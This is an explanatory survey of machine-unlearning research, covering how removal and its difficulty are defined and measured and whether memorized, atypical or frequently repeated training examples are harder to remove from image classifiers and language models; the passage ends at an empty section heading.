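# Which training examples are hardest to remove from a model, and why

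## What does it mean to remove a training example, and how is difficulty measured?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data, without retraining it from scratch. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Privacy law drove most of the early work. European data protection rules give people a right to have their data deleted, and a person may invoke that right after a company has trained a model on the data. Developers may also want to remove examples that are mislabeled, copyrighted, or "poisoned", meaning planted by an attacker.

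*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) cites five earlier studies in which unlearning erased some examples reliably and left others in place. Researchers suspect four main causes of this difference: how strongly the model memorized the example (roughly, how much training on the example raises the model's chance of getting it right), how often the example occurred in the data, how closely it resembles data that must stay, and when it appeared during training. Testing any of these requires agreed definitions of successful removal and of difficulty, but researchers currently use several of each.

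### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set S is the part of a training set D to be removed, and the retain set D∖S is everything else. Running the original training procedure from scratch on the retain set alone produces the retrained model. The field treats this model as the standard for successful removal because it was not trained on the forget set, so nothing in it can come from those examples.

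Under this standard, a model can fully unlearn an example and still classify it correctly. If S holds one ordinary photograph of a cat and the retain set holds thousands more, the retrained model will still recognise the cat in that photograph, and so should the unlearned one. Triantafillou and colleagues describe removal as targeting only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set.

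Researchers retrain small image classifiers many times over, but retraining large language models is impractical. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge even partial retraining prohibitively expensive at billions or trillions of parameters. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add that outside auditors could not retrain these models because they have no access to the proprietary training data. Researchers therefore use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model. A 2023 unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference drew nearly 1,200 teams and allowed them roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

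Because retraining a large model takes so much compute, experiments that compare an unlearned model with one actually retrained mostly use small classifiers, or language models in which only a short final stage of training needs repeating. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, takes the second approach. Researchers fine-tune a language model on biographies of 200 fictitious authors and then try to remove some of the authors.

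Training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of examples), so the same procedure yields a slightly different model on every run. The formal definition therefore compares distributions of models. Write A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. Then U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

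$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta$$

For any property a finished model might have, the probability that an unlearned model has it can be at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model has it, plus a small allowance δ, and the same bound holds with the two models swapped. When ε = δ = 0, the two distributions are identical, which is called exact unlearning. When ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 1.1, so if 20% of retrained models have a property, between about 18% and 22% of unlearned models must have it. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) credits this kind of definition to a 2019 paper by Ginart and colleagues, who were inspired by differential privacy, a framework that bounds how much any one person's data can affect a result.

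*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the report on the NeurIPS competition, turns the definition into a test in which a judge guesses whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining. If a judge errs only 10% of the time in each direction, then (with δ = 0) ε is at least log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. If the best judge errs 40% of the time in each direction, the estimate falls to about 0.4. The organisers ran the test on the models' outputs, because weights are too numerous to compare directly. They ran it separately for each forget-set example, because two methods with similar overall ε can behave very differently on individual examples.

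Some versions of the definition require a single ε that holds for every dataset and every forget set. The competition's version fixes the dataset and forget set, so ε can vary from one forget set to another. This variation is necessary for comparing how hard different sets are to remove.

### How the main methods work

Fine-tuning on retained data is the simplest method. The developer continues ordinary training on the retain set alone, because neural networks tend to lose what they are no longer trained on. *Instance-Level Difficulty* (Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues, 2024) excluded this method from its experiments because earlier studies had found it ineffective for single examples, especially when many similar ones remain in the data.

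Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, on the forget set. It is a forget-only method, meaning it needs only the trained model and the forget set. It has no built-in stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in a simple classifier that the update from an example stays about as strong after the model has stopped predicting it. On TOFU, they found that general performance dropped to zero and the model's output turned to gibberish.

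The obvious fix is to combine the two methods, raising the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. This is called NegGrad+ in papers on image classifiers and GradDiff in papers on language models.

Relabelling methods train the model to give different answers for the forget examples. Random-label assigns them random labels. SalUn does much the same but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. A similar method for language models trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set.

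Preference-style losses borrow from the techniques that developers use to steer language models towards answers people prefer. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, treats each forget-set answer y to a prompt x as a rejected one and minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

where r is the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, divided by the probability before unlearning began, β is a setting, and E stands for the average over the forget set. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, an answer at a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.18. So NPO has the brake that gradient ascent lacks.

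*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that that brake is flawed because it measures progress from each answer's starting point, which is a poor guide to how far the answer still has to go. The paper's variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and uses the answer's probability adjusted for its length. Under NPO, the half of the TOFU forget set with the shortest answers ended further from the retrained model than the half with the longest (forget quality 0.58 against 0.81). How difficult an example appears to remove therefore depends partly on the method.

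Fan and colleagues also compared the methods by removing 5% of TOFU's authors from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Forget quality here is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned and retrained models' answers on the forget set. A value near 1 means the test finds no difference, and a value near 0 means the answers clearly differ. The NPO and SimNPO runs also included a retain loss.

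| Model | Forget quality | General utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | below 0.01 | 0.56 |
| "I don't know" answers | below 0.01 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

SimNPO looks nearly perfect in this table, but in the detailed scores, its probability score on questions about the authors who were meant to stay is 0.56, compared with 0.99 for the retrained model. Whether removal worked, and whether it was hard, therefore depends on which scores are used.

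### Three meanings of "hard"

One way to measure how hard an example is to remove is by how far the model's outputs on it, after unlearning, still differ from a retrained model's. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) measure this for each example separately. They take many unlearned and many retrained models, record how strongly each favours the correct answer, and compute the divergence between the two sets of scores, where zero is a perfect match. They also explain why the divergence varies so much within a single forget set. Suppose the retrained model's loss would be 0.2 on one photograph and 4.0 on another. Gradient ascent raises the loss on both, but it should stop at a different point for each, and nobody knows those points without retraining. If it stops early, the second photograph's loss is still too low, but by the time that loss reaches 4.0, the first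 photograph's has risen well past 0.2. They call this the missing targets problem.

One measure of difficulty is the number of steps removal takes, which depends on when removal counts as complete. Sepahvand and colleagues count the passes through the data until a score such as forget-set accuracy comes within 5% of the retrained model's. Rizwan and colleagues run until the model changes its answer on the example. These two rules conflict for a typical example. A retrained model would still answer it correctly, so the first rule may require no steps, while the second requires continuing until the model gets an easy case wrong. Some studies of language models compare only the speed of forgetting, without using a retrained model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), for example, tracks the log-likelihood of the response to be unlearned.

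An example can also be hard to remove because removing it makes the model worse at other things. In *PreUnlearn* (2026), gradient ascent on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model most harmed its predictions on text close to the forget set, the examples to be removed. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about 5.2-fold in the nearest of three distance bands, 3.8-fold in the middle one and 2.4-fold in the farthest.

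*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that strongly memorized examples are harder to unlearn, so they may need more steps, and the extra steps may hurt performance on retained data. Each link is plausible but not guaranteed.

The best evidence that measures of difficulty can disagree comes from Rizwan and colleagues, who removed examples one at a time from image classifiers, using four methods on three datasets. Different measures identified different examples as hard. Two of the methods, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, removed every example. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on retained data and disagree with it on the forget set. No example was hard for these two methods if difficulty means only whether the example can be removed, but some of the removals still damaged the model.

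Step counts were no more consistent. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Rizwan and colleagues correlated the number of passes with an overall score for how easily each example was removed. If hard examples take longer, the correlation should be negative. It was −0.85 for gradient ascent but only −0.36 for SCRUB. For SalUn it was +0.44, so examples that took more passes tended to score as easier to remove. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the model's performance after unlearning is the best guide to difficulty, and some of the correlations behind that conclusion are close to 1.

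Those figures deserve less weight because the overall score includes the change on test data, so a strong correlation with test accuracy partly results from how the score is defined.

### The tug-of-war score

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, fold distance and damage into a single number, which later studies of difficulty often use. They call it "tug-of-war", or ToW. Write a_u for the unlearned model's accuracy on some set of data and a_r for the retrained model's accuracy on the same set. Then

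$$\text{ToW}=(1-|a_u-a_r|_{\text{forget}})\times(1-|a_u-a_r|_{\text{retain}})\times(1-|a_u-a_r|_{\text{test}})$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the unlearned model matches the retrained one on all three sets. For example, suppose the unlearned model scores 0.90 on the forget set, 0.97 on the retain set and 0.88 on test data, while the retrained model scores 0.60, 0.99 and 0.90. The gaps are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02, so ToW = 0.70 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.67. Nearly all of the drop below 1 comes from the forget set, which the unlearned model still fits too well.

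Suppose a second model scores 0.62 on the forget set, which is almost exactly right, but only 0.80 on the retain set and 0.75 on test data. Its ToW is 0.98 × 0.81 × 0.85, or about 0.67. This matches the first model's score, even though the first model failed to forget and the second forgot but lost accuracy on the retain and test data. ToW also doesn't show the direction of an error, so the first model would get the same 0.67 if its forget accuracy were 0.30 instead of 0.90. A ToW figure is much more useful when its three factors are reported with it.

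### Membership inference

Accuracy is a coarse measure, since a model can give the same answer with very different confidence. A membership inference attack uses finer differences in a model's behaviour to guess whether an example was in the training data. It works because models tend to be more confident, with lower loss, on data they trained on.

In its basic form, which both Zhao and colleagues and Sepahvand and colleagues use, the attack is a simple classifier. The researcher trains it to tell from the model's outputs whether an example was in the training data, then runs it on the model's outputs for the forget set. The usual score is the share of forget examples that it classifies as not in the training data.

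The share of the forget set that the attack classifies as unseen should match the share for the retrained model, which need not be 100%. If the attack classifies 70% as unseen after unlearning and 85% after retraining (invented figures again), the gap is 0.15. Without this comparison, a method could score well just by raising the loss on forgotten examples far above its level in a retrained model. The basic attack also applies the same rule to every example, so it misses traces that stronger attacks can detect by fitting a separate rule to each one.

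### Removing an example and removing a fact

Suppose four hundred documents in a training set give a politician's birthplace, and someone asks to have one of them removed. A model retrained without that document would still learn the birthplace from the other 399, so if a model can still give the birthplace after unlearning, that doesn't mean the unlearning failed.

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different goals. One is to undo the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set S, which they call "untraining" and most papers call unlearning. The other is to remove the whole fact, concept or behaviour that those examples represent. For that goal, the right comparison is a model trained on no examples of the concept, whether inside or outside S. The two goals coincide only if S contains every such example. Membership inference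 suits the first goal but can mislead on the second, because the attack may find no trace of S in a model that has learned the concept from other sources.

Removing a fact takes more than deleting the sentences that state it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares forget sets of 236 examples each, with and without the facts that support the target. Including the supporting facts raised the effectiveness score of one NPO variant from 0.716 to 0.883, but lowered its score for preserving nearby knowledge from 0.924 to 0.891. All five methods in the comparison showed this trade-off.

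A model can also stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a test on multiple-choice science questions, using a model trained on several orderings of the options. Of the forget-set questions that unlearned models got wrong in the original order, they answered 25% correctly in every other order. The figure for the retrained model was 6%, which serves as a baseline because a model can answer some questions without having trained on them. On a second benchmark, the difference nearly vanished (9% for the unlearned models and 7% for the retrained model).

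## Are memorized examples harder to remove?

Studies of image classifiers mostly measure memorization with a score that Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, proposed. It compares models that trained on an example with models that trained on everything except that example. For example i, with input x_i and recorded label y_i, in a training set D,

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

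where A is the training procedure and f is a model that it produces.

Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 models on the full dataset and another 1,000 without one image (the figures here are invented). If the image is an ordinary photograph of a cat, perhaps 990 models in the first group and 970 in the second label it "cat", which gives a score of 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02. If the image is a truck mislabelled "cat", the counts might be 980 and 10, for a score of 0.97. A cat half hidden behind a curtain might get 960 and 460, for a score of 0.50.

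High memorization scores go mainly to atypical and mislabelled examples, because a model can learn little about their labels from the rest of the data. Some of this memorization is useful. In Feldman's theory, when a dataset contains many rare cases, a classifier has to memorize some of them to come close to the best possible accuracy on new data.

### Why a low score should mean easy removal

Zhao and colleagues argue from the definition of the memorization score. If an example's score is near zero, models predict it about equally well whether or not they trained on it. On that example, the original model therefore already behaves like a model retrained without it, so there is almost nothing to remove. If the score is near 1, the original model gets the example right and the retrained model would get it wrong, so an unlearning method has to change the answer.

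*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) applies similar reasoning to federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. It argues that unlearning in this setting should target only the memorized information.

The argument is sound for one example at a time, but removal requests often cover many. If a photograph appears twice in the data, each copy scores near zero because the model can still learn the label from the other copy. Removing both could still change the model's answer.

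The definition also doesn't establish that a larger change is harder to make. A highly memorized image might need a large change that is easy to make and harms nothing else.

### Three groups of images

Zhao and colleagues computed the score for every training image in two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). They built three forget sets of 3,000 images from each collection's 45,000 training images, using the images with the lowest scores, the highest scores, and the scores nearest 0.5. They then ran a range of unlearning methods on each set and measured the results with the tug-of-war (ToW) score, where 1 means a perfect match with the retrained model.

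The retrained models correctly classified fewer of the more memorized images, as the definition of memorization implies. On CIFAR-10 they correctly classified 99.7% of the low-memorization images, 73.6% of the medium ones and 23.4% of the high ones. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 99.9%, 52.6% and 2.6%.

| ToW after unlearning | CIFAR-10 low | CIFAR-10 medium | CIFAR-10 high | CIFAR-100 low | CIFAR-100 medium | CIFAR-100 high |
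|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.986 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 0.761 | 0.594 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.538 |
| Random-label | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 | 0.770 | 0.548 | 0.409 |

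The top row supports the "nothing to remove" argument. On the low-memorization sets, leaving the model unchanged scores above 0.98, and hardly any method does better. The basic membership inference attack also supports the argument. On CIFAR-10, it classified none of these images as unseen by the original model and only 1% as unseen by the retrained one.

Fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all have lower ToW on more highly memorized examples, though for different reasons. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed too little, leaving 45.8% of the highly memorized images correctly classified when the target was 23.4%. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ came close to its target (5.6% against 2.6%) but reduced test accuracy to 67.8%, compared with 73.6% for the retrained model.

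The two relabelling methods, SalUn and Random-label, reverse the trend on CIFAR-10 and do best on highly memorized images. They push the model towards wrong answers, which suits images that the retrained model would usually get wrong but not ordinary photographs that it would still recognise. SalUn cut accuracy on the low-memorization set to 81.3%, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues call this over-forgetting. It made the "unlearned" images conspicuous, as the attack classified 96% of them as unseen after SalUn, compared with 1% after retraining.

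This reversal does not appear on CIFAR-100, where SalUn left accuracy on the low-memorization set at 99.9%, the same as retraining, and did worst on the high-memorization set. Tuning may partly explain the CIFAR-10 result. Zhao and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best ToW within a fixed range. Settings weak enough to leave the model unchanged would have scored 0.988 on the low-memorization set, but the range probably didn't include any that weak.

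The highly memorized images finished furthest from the retrained model largely because they started furthest from it. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised ToW from 0.723 to 0.884 on the medium set, which is 58% of the possible gain, and from 0.231 to 0.760 on the high set, which is 69%. NegGrad+ also achieved a larger share of the possible gain on the high set on both datasets, as did fine-tuning and SCRUB on CIFAR-100.

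Zhao and colleagues call highly memorized images harder to unlearn in their main text, but in an appendix caption they call unlearning "more effective" on these images because accuracy drops most there. For someone who has asked for deletion, the difference that remains after unlearning is what matters, and it is larger for memorized images.

### Removing the groups one after another

Since different methods suited different groups, Zhao and colleagues devised RUM (Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm). It splits the forget set by memorization score and unlearns the groups one at a time, treating any group not yet unlearned as retained data. They tested it on a forget set of 3,000 images, 1,000 from each level of memorization.

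They ran each method three ways: on the whole forget set at once, on three random groups in sequence, and on the three memorization groups in sequence. L1-sparse, in the table below, fine-tunes the model with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

| ToW on CIFAR-10 | One pass | Random groups | Memorization groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
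| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

Splitting a forget set gives each step fewer images to remove and runs the method three times. Either change might help by itself, so the random groups serve as a control, with both changes but no sorting by memorization. They did worse than a single pass for three of the four methods and no better for SalUn, so the improvement must come from grouping images of similar memorization. With NegGrad+, random groups undid nearly all the forgetting, and the final model still classified 99.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 64.2% for the retrained model.

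Sorting probably helps because a single setting can't suit every image in a mixed set. In one pass, SalUn lowered accuracy on the forget set to 40.1%, well below the target. With memorization groups, accuracy was 62.9%, close to the target. SalUn still pushed accuracy on the easy images too low at first, but it recovered during the later steps. Zhao and colleagues found it hard to lower accuracy on low-memorization images and keep it low, presumably because the model keeps learning the same labels from the retained data.

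Choosing a method for each group raised ToW on CIFAR-10 to 0.965. The best combination left the low-memorization images alone, used fine-tuning for the medium ones and SalUn for the high ones. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best choice for every group, and sorting the images by memorization was enough to raise its score from 0.861 to 0.921.

A developer trying to avoid retraining is unlikely to reach 0.965, because they have no retrained model to compare against. Zhao and colleagues did, and at each step they adjusted the settings until accuracy matched that model's. They tuned the random groups the same way, so the control comparison is fair.

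The order of the groups can also have effects that ToW doesn't measure. SalUn's ToW was 0.887 when it started with the least memorized images and 0.881 when it started with the most memorized. But the share of the forget set that the attack classified as unseen differed from the retrained model's share by 0.031 in the first case and 0.221 in the second.

Exact memorization scores are also slow to compute. For CIFAR-10, computing them takes roughly 950 times as long as retraining the model once, based on the running times that Zhao and colleagues report. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) lists this computation among RUM's main limitations, although faster proxies for the score exist.

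*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) used such stand-ins to run fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and SalUn through RUM by default on a newer type of image model. Using RUM as the default shows how far the idea has spread, but it doesn't retest whether memorized images are harder to remove.

### Later tests, and one contrary result

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* does test it, on a larger scale. It uses scores that Feldman and Zhang had already computed for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes. Each forget set held about 5% of the training data.

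On ImageNet, the trend held for relabelling methods as well. From the low-memorization set to the high one, ToW fell from 0.885 to 0.788 for NegGrad+, from 0.867 to 0.746 for Random-label, and from 0.950 to 0.450 for SalUn. The over-forgetting that Zhao and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 therefore looks specific to particular settings and datasets.

The CIFAR-100 results were less orderly. NegGrad+ again did worst on the highly memorized set, but SalUn scored 0.717 on the low set, 0.831 on the medium set and 0.699 on the high set. SCRUB scored 0.584 on the high set and 0.127 on the low set.

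That last low score must come from damage to retained and test data, not from over-forgetting. This version of ToW uses signed differences, so forgetting more than the retrained model raises the score. The forget-set factor can hardly drop below 1, because a retrained model gets nearly all low-memorization images right. Using a different optimiser during unlearning avoided the damage and raised the score to 0.976, which shows that a badly chosen setting can harm a model even when the images need no removal.

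*Re-understanding Graph Unlearning through Memorization* (2026) extends the finding to networks that learn from graphs, such as papers linked by citations. It reports that highly memorized nodes are harder to unlearn and concludes that the memorization score reliably indicates difficulty. It then defines a node's difficulty as its memorization score. This definition is convenient for designing a method, but experiments that rely on it can't provide further evidence that memorized nodes are harder to unlearn.

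*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that stronger memorization makes forgetting easier. (Khanna also co-wrote *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, which argues that memorized examples are harder to remove.) In their largest experiment, Chang and Khanna added random noise to CIFAR-10 images at three strengths and trained a network on each version until it classified every training image correctly. Stronger noise forces more memorization because the network has to fit random detail that no other image shares. They then unlearned 10% of the images by raising the loss on those while lowering it on the rest.

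| Average forget-set loss | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| After 250 steps | 0.18 | 0.17 | 1.14 |
| After 450 steps | 2.50 | 2.93 | 5.58 |

Loss rose much faster under the strongest noise. The weak and medium conditions are hard to tell apart because their standard deviations at step 450 were 2.35 and 1.29, respectively.

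This result conflicts with the earlier ones less than it seems to. Chang and Khanna measured how quickly the loss rises, but didn't compare it with a retrained model's loss. A retrained model would probably have a high loss on heavily distorted images like theirs. The loss on memorized examples may rise quickly because it has further to rise, and it can still be far from the retrained model's. They also compared whole models trained on different data, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared images within one model. Their experiment does undermine the idea that memorization fixes an example more firmly in the model.

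### Passages in language models

Computing Feldman's score takes many retrained models, which rules it out for large language models. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, use a cheaper measure called exact memorization. They feed the model a passage and count how often its top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) is correct:

$$g(x)=\frac{\text{number of tokens predicted correctly from the preceding text}}{T-1}$$

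where T is the length of the passage in tokens. Unlike Feldman's score, this involves no model that trained without the passage. Some of what it counts is ordinary fluency: the models in their study correctly predict 30% to 34% of the tokens in text they have never seen.

Earlier work stopped unlearning once the average score over the forget set fell to the average for unseen text. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou show that individual passages can still score far from that average. They took 32 passages that language models in the GPT-Neo family were known to reproduce easily and applied gradient ascent until the average met a threshold of about 33%. Five passages still scored above 60%, and eight had dropped below 10%. They count very low scores as failures too, because an attacker may notice text that a model avoids to an unnatural degree.

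Their remedy, selective gradient ascent, trains only on passages whose memorization is above a chosen limit, and it reselects them after each pass through the data. If no passage exceeds the limit but average memorization is still too high, the method continues with the most memorized passages. They compared it with plain gradient ascent on forget sets of 16 passages, counting how many passages ended above 60% or below 15%.

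| Model size (parameters) | Outliers before unlearning | Plain gradient ascent | Selective gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 16.0 | 7.0 | 0.8 |

In the two larger models, this improvement came with little loss of performance. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on dialogue tasks fell from 12.9 to 12.6 with the selective method and to 11.3 with the plain one. In the smallest model, both methods reduced dialogue performance by about 80%.

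The experiment is a good argument for treating passages individually, as RUM does with groups of images. It is weaker evidence on whether the most memorized passages are the hardest to remove, because all the passages were heavily memorized at the start and the results don't show which of them turned out to be hard to remove. The cut-offs are also the same for every passage, though a retrained model might well score 60% on a passage full of stock phrases.

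Bărbulescu and Triantafillou propose one way that heavy memorization could block removal. Task arithmetic trains the model further on the forget set, records how the weights move, and then moves them the opposite way. If the model has already memorized the text well, more training should barely move the weights, which leaves little to reverse. They therefore ran selective gradient ascent first, to loosen the memorization. Their results don't show the expected failure, at least for 16 passages. Task arithmetic alone left about two outliers in each model, and adding the gradient ascent stage left three or four.

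It is also hard to remove some memorized texts without affecting similar ones. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of language models built for studying memorization, includes a test of removing some training texts while keeping similar ones, using passages from little-read books and short biographies. None of the three unlearning methods reached the target behaviour on both the texts to be kept and comparable texts the model had never seen.

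### Random strings and ordinary sentences

A model can learn a random string such as "x7Qp29LmZ4" almost only by memorizing it, because nothing else in the training data helps predict it. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) compared removing such strings with removing ordinary sentences.

Baluta and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between English and German, adding forget sets of 512 items to its training data. Some sets held random ten-character strings (out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the rest), and others held ordinary sentence pairs (in-distribution data). Each set's items appeared once, ten times or a hundred times. For reference, they trained a second model without the forget sets. They then ran gradient ascent on one forget set at a time, with 16 steps covering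 the whole set once.

The paper measured removal by "generalized exposure". For each item, this computes a soft rank of the model's loss among its losses on a pool of unseen texts, then compares that rank with the reference model's. Zero means that the two ranks match. A positive value means that the unlearned model's loss on the item is still too low relative to the unseen texts, and a negative value means that unlearning has gone too far.

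The random strings took longer to remove. After one full pass, their average exposure was still above 1, which Baluta and colleagues interpret as the strings being about half as surprising as random strings the model had never seen. Removing them hardly reduced translation quality. Exposure fell much faster for the ordinary sentences, but translation quality also fell rapidly. The reference model translates about as well as the original, so successful removal should have had almost no effect on translation quality in either case.

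So a random string is harder to remove if difficulty means the number of steps, and easier if it means collateral damage. Both are true because the string has little in common with other text. The model's predictions on the string must change a lot before they match those for an unseen string, but little else depends on what the model learned from it. Ordinary sentences share words and grammar with the text the model must still translate, and gradient ascent uses no retained data to protect that shared knowledge. Baluta and colleagues suggest adding training on retained data, which might reduce the damage. Their comparison therefore applies most directly to methods that train only on the examples to be forgotten.

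The same study looked at which ordinary sentences the model memorizes most. It defines memorization as a sentence's log-probability under the model trained on it, minus its log-probability under the reference model. It uses "difficulty" to mean how improbable a sentence is under the reference model, not how hard the sentence is to remove. Memorization correlated only weakly with this improbability for sentences that appeared once in training, but strongly for repeated ones.

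Some of that strong correlation comes from how memorization is calculated. Suppose the reference model gives two sentences log-probabilities of −40 and −80. After one exposure, the trained model might give them −38 and −79, so their memorization scores are 2 and 1, with no clear link to surprise. After a hundred exposures, it might have nearly memorized both and give each −2. The scores are then 38 and 78, and the more surprising sentence must score higher because it started lower. The correlation shows that repetition makes surprising sentences about as probable as predictable ones, but not that surprising sentences are harder to remove.

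The paper is inconsistent about removal. Baluta and colleagues write in the introduction to their experiments that unlearning more memorized or more difficult examples does more damage to the model. But their results for difficulty point slightly the other way. When they grouped sentences by how surprising each one was, the most surprising sentences had a somewhat better trade-off between removal and translation quality. Among repeated sentences, gradient ascent was less likely to push the surprising ones past the point where they matched the reference model.

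## Does repetition in the training data make an example harder to remove?

Researchers suspect that repeated examples are hard to remove because a model has many chances to learn them. For *Hubble*, researchers inserted passages up to 256 times each into the training data of models with one or eight billion parameters. They chose at random which passages to repeat, since in ordinary web text it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. The models memorized a passage better when its copies made up a larger share of the corpus. But the researchers tested removal only on passages inserted 256 times, so they didn't compare passages with many copies to passages with few.

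### Ten biographies of the same person

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) did make that comparison in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They used templates to write six-sentence biographies of 10,000 invented people, giving each person's birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then trained four small GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, from scratch on the biographies and on questions and answers about half of the people.

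About a sixth of the people formed a high-count group with ten biographies each, and another sixth formed a low-count group with one each. The ten biographies of a high-count person gave the same facts in different words, so the experiment varied the number of exposures and the variety of wordings together. Training ran through the data 100 times, so even a low-count biography appeared in training at least 100 times, and the experiment compared frequent facts with very frequent ones.

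Krishnan and colleagues tested recall by asking questions, such as which company a person worked for, and by giving the model the beginning of a biography, in newly chosen wording, to see whether it filled in the company. Before unlearning, the models completed biographies with about 99% accuracy and answered questions about both groups with about 80% accuracy. Although the groups started with similar accuracy, the models may have been more confident about the people they had seen more often.

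The unlearning step used only questions and answers about one attribute of one group at a time, plus training on retained questions to limit the damage. When Krishnan and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove employers from the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But the model still completed the biographies of high-count people about 20 percentage points more often than those of the other group. Someone who checked only the questions would have thought the two removals equally successful.

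The experiment had no retrained model for comparison, but this matters less than usual. A model never trained on an invented person's biographies could only guess the employer, whether the original data held one biography or ten. The target score is therefore about equally low for both groups, and the 20-point difference reflects a real difference in how far each group ended from that target. With memorized images, by contrast, the retrained model's accuracy differs greatly from group to group.

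The experiment tests the removal of training examples less directly, because the forget set contained questions that had never been in the training data and left out the biographies the model had learned the facts from. It tests whether a developer can remove a fact by training against questions about it.

### Larger models and the "I don't know" exception

The difference between the groups also appeared with SimNPO and in the larger GPT-2 models. Larger models stopped answering the questions but kept more of the biographies, so the gap between the two kinds of recall widened with model size. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure becomes harder as models get larger.

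The unlearning settings might also explain this result. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.0002 for the two smaller models and 0.00008 for the two larger ones, and they gave retained data slightly more weight in the larger models. Bigger networks often need smaller learning rates, so the lower rate was reasonable, but gentler updates might also have left more of the biographies intact.

Training the model to reply "I don't know" was the exception to the frequency effect. With this method, biography completion never fell below 98% for either frequent or rare facts, so too little was removed to show whether the two are equally easy to remove. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the phrase had never appeared in the models' training data, and that the models simply memorized it as the reply to these questions.

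### Real facts in a larger model

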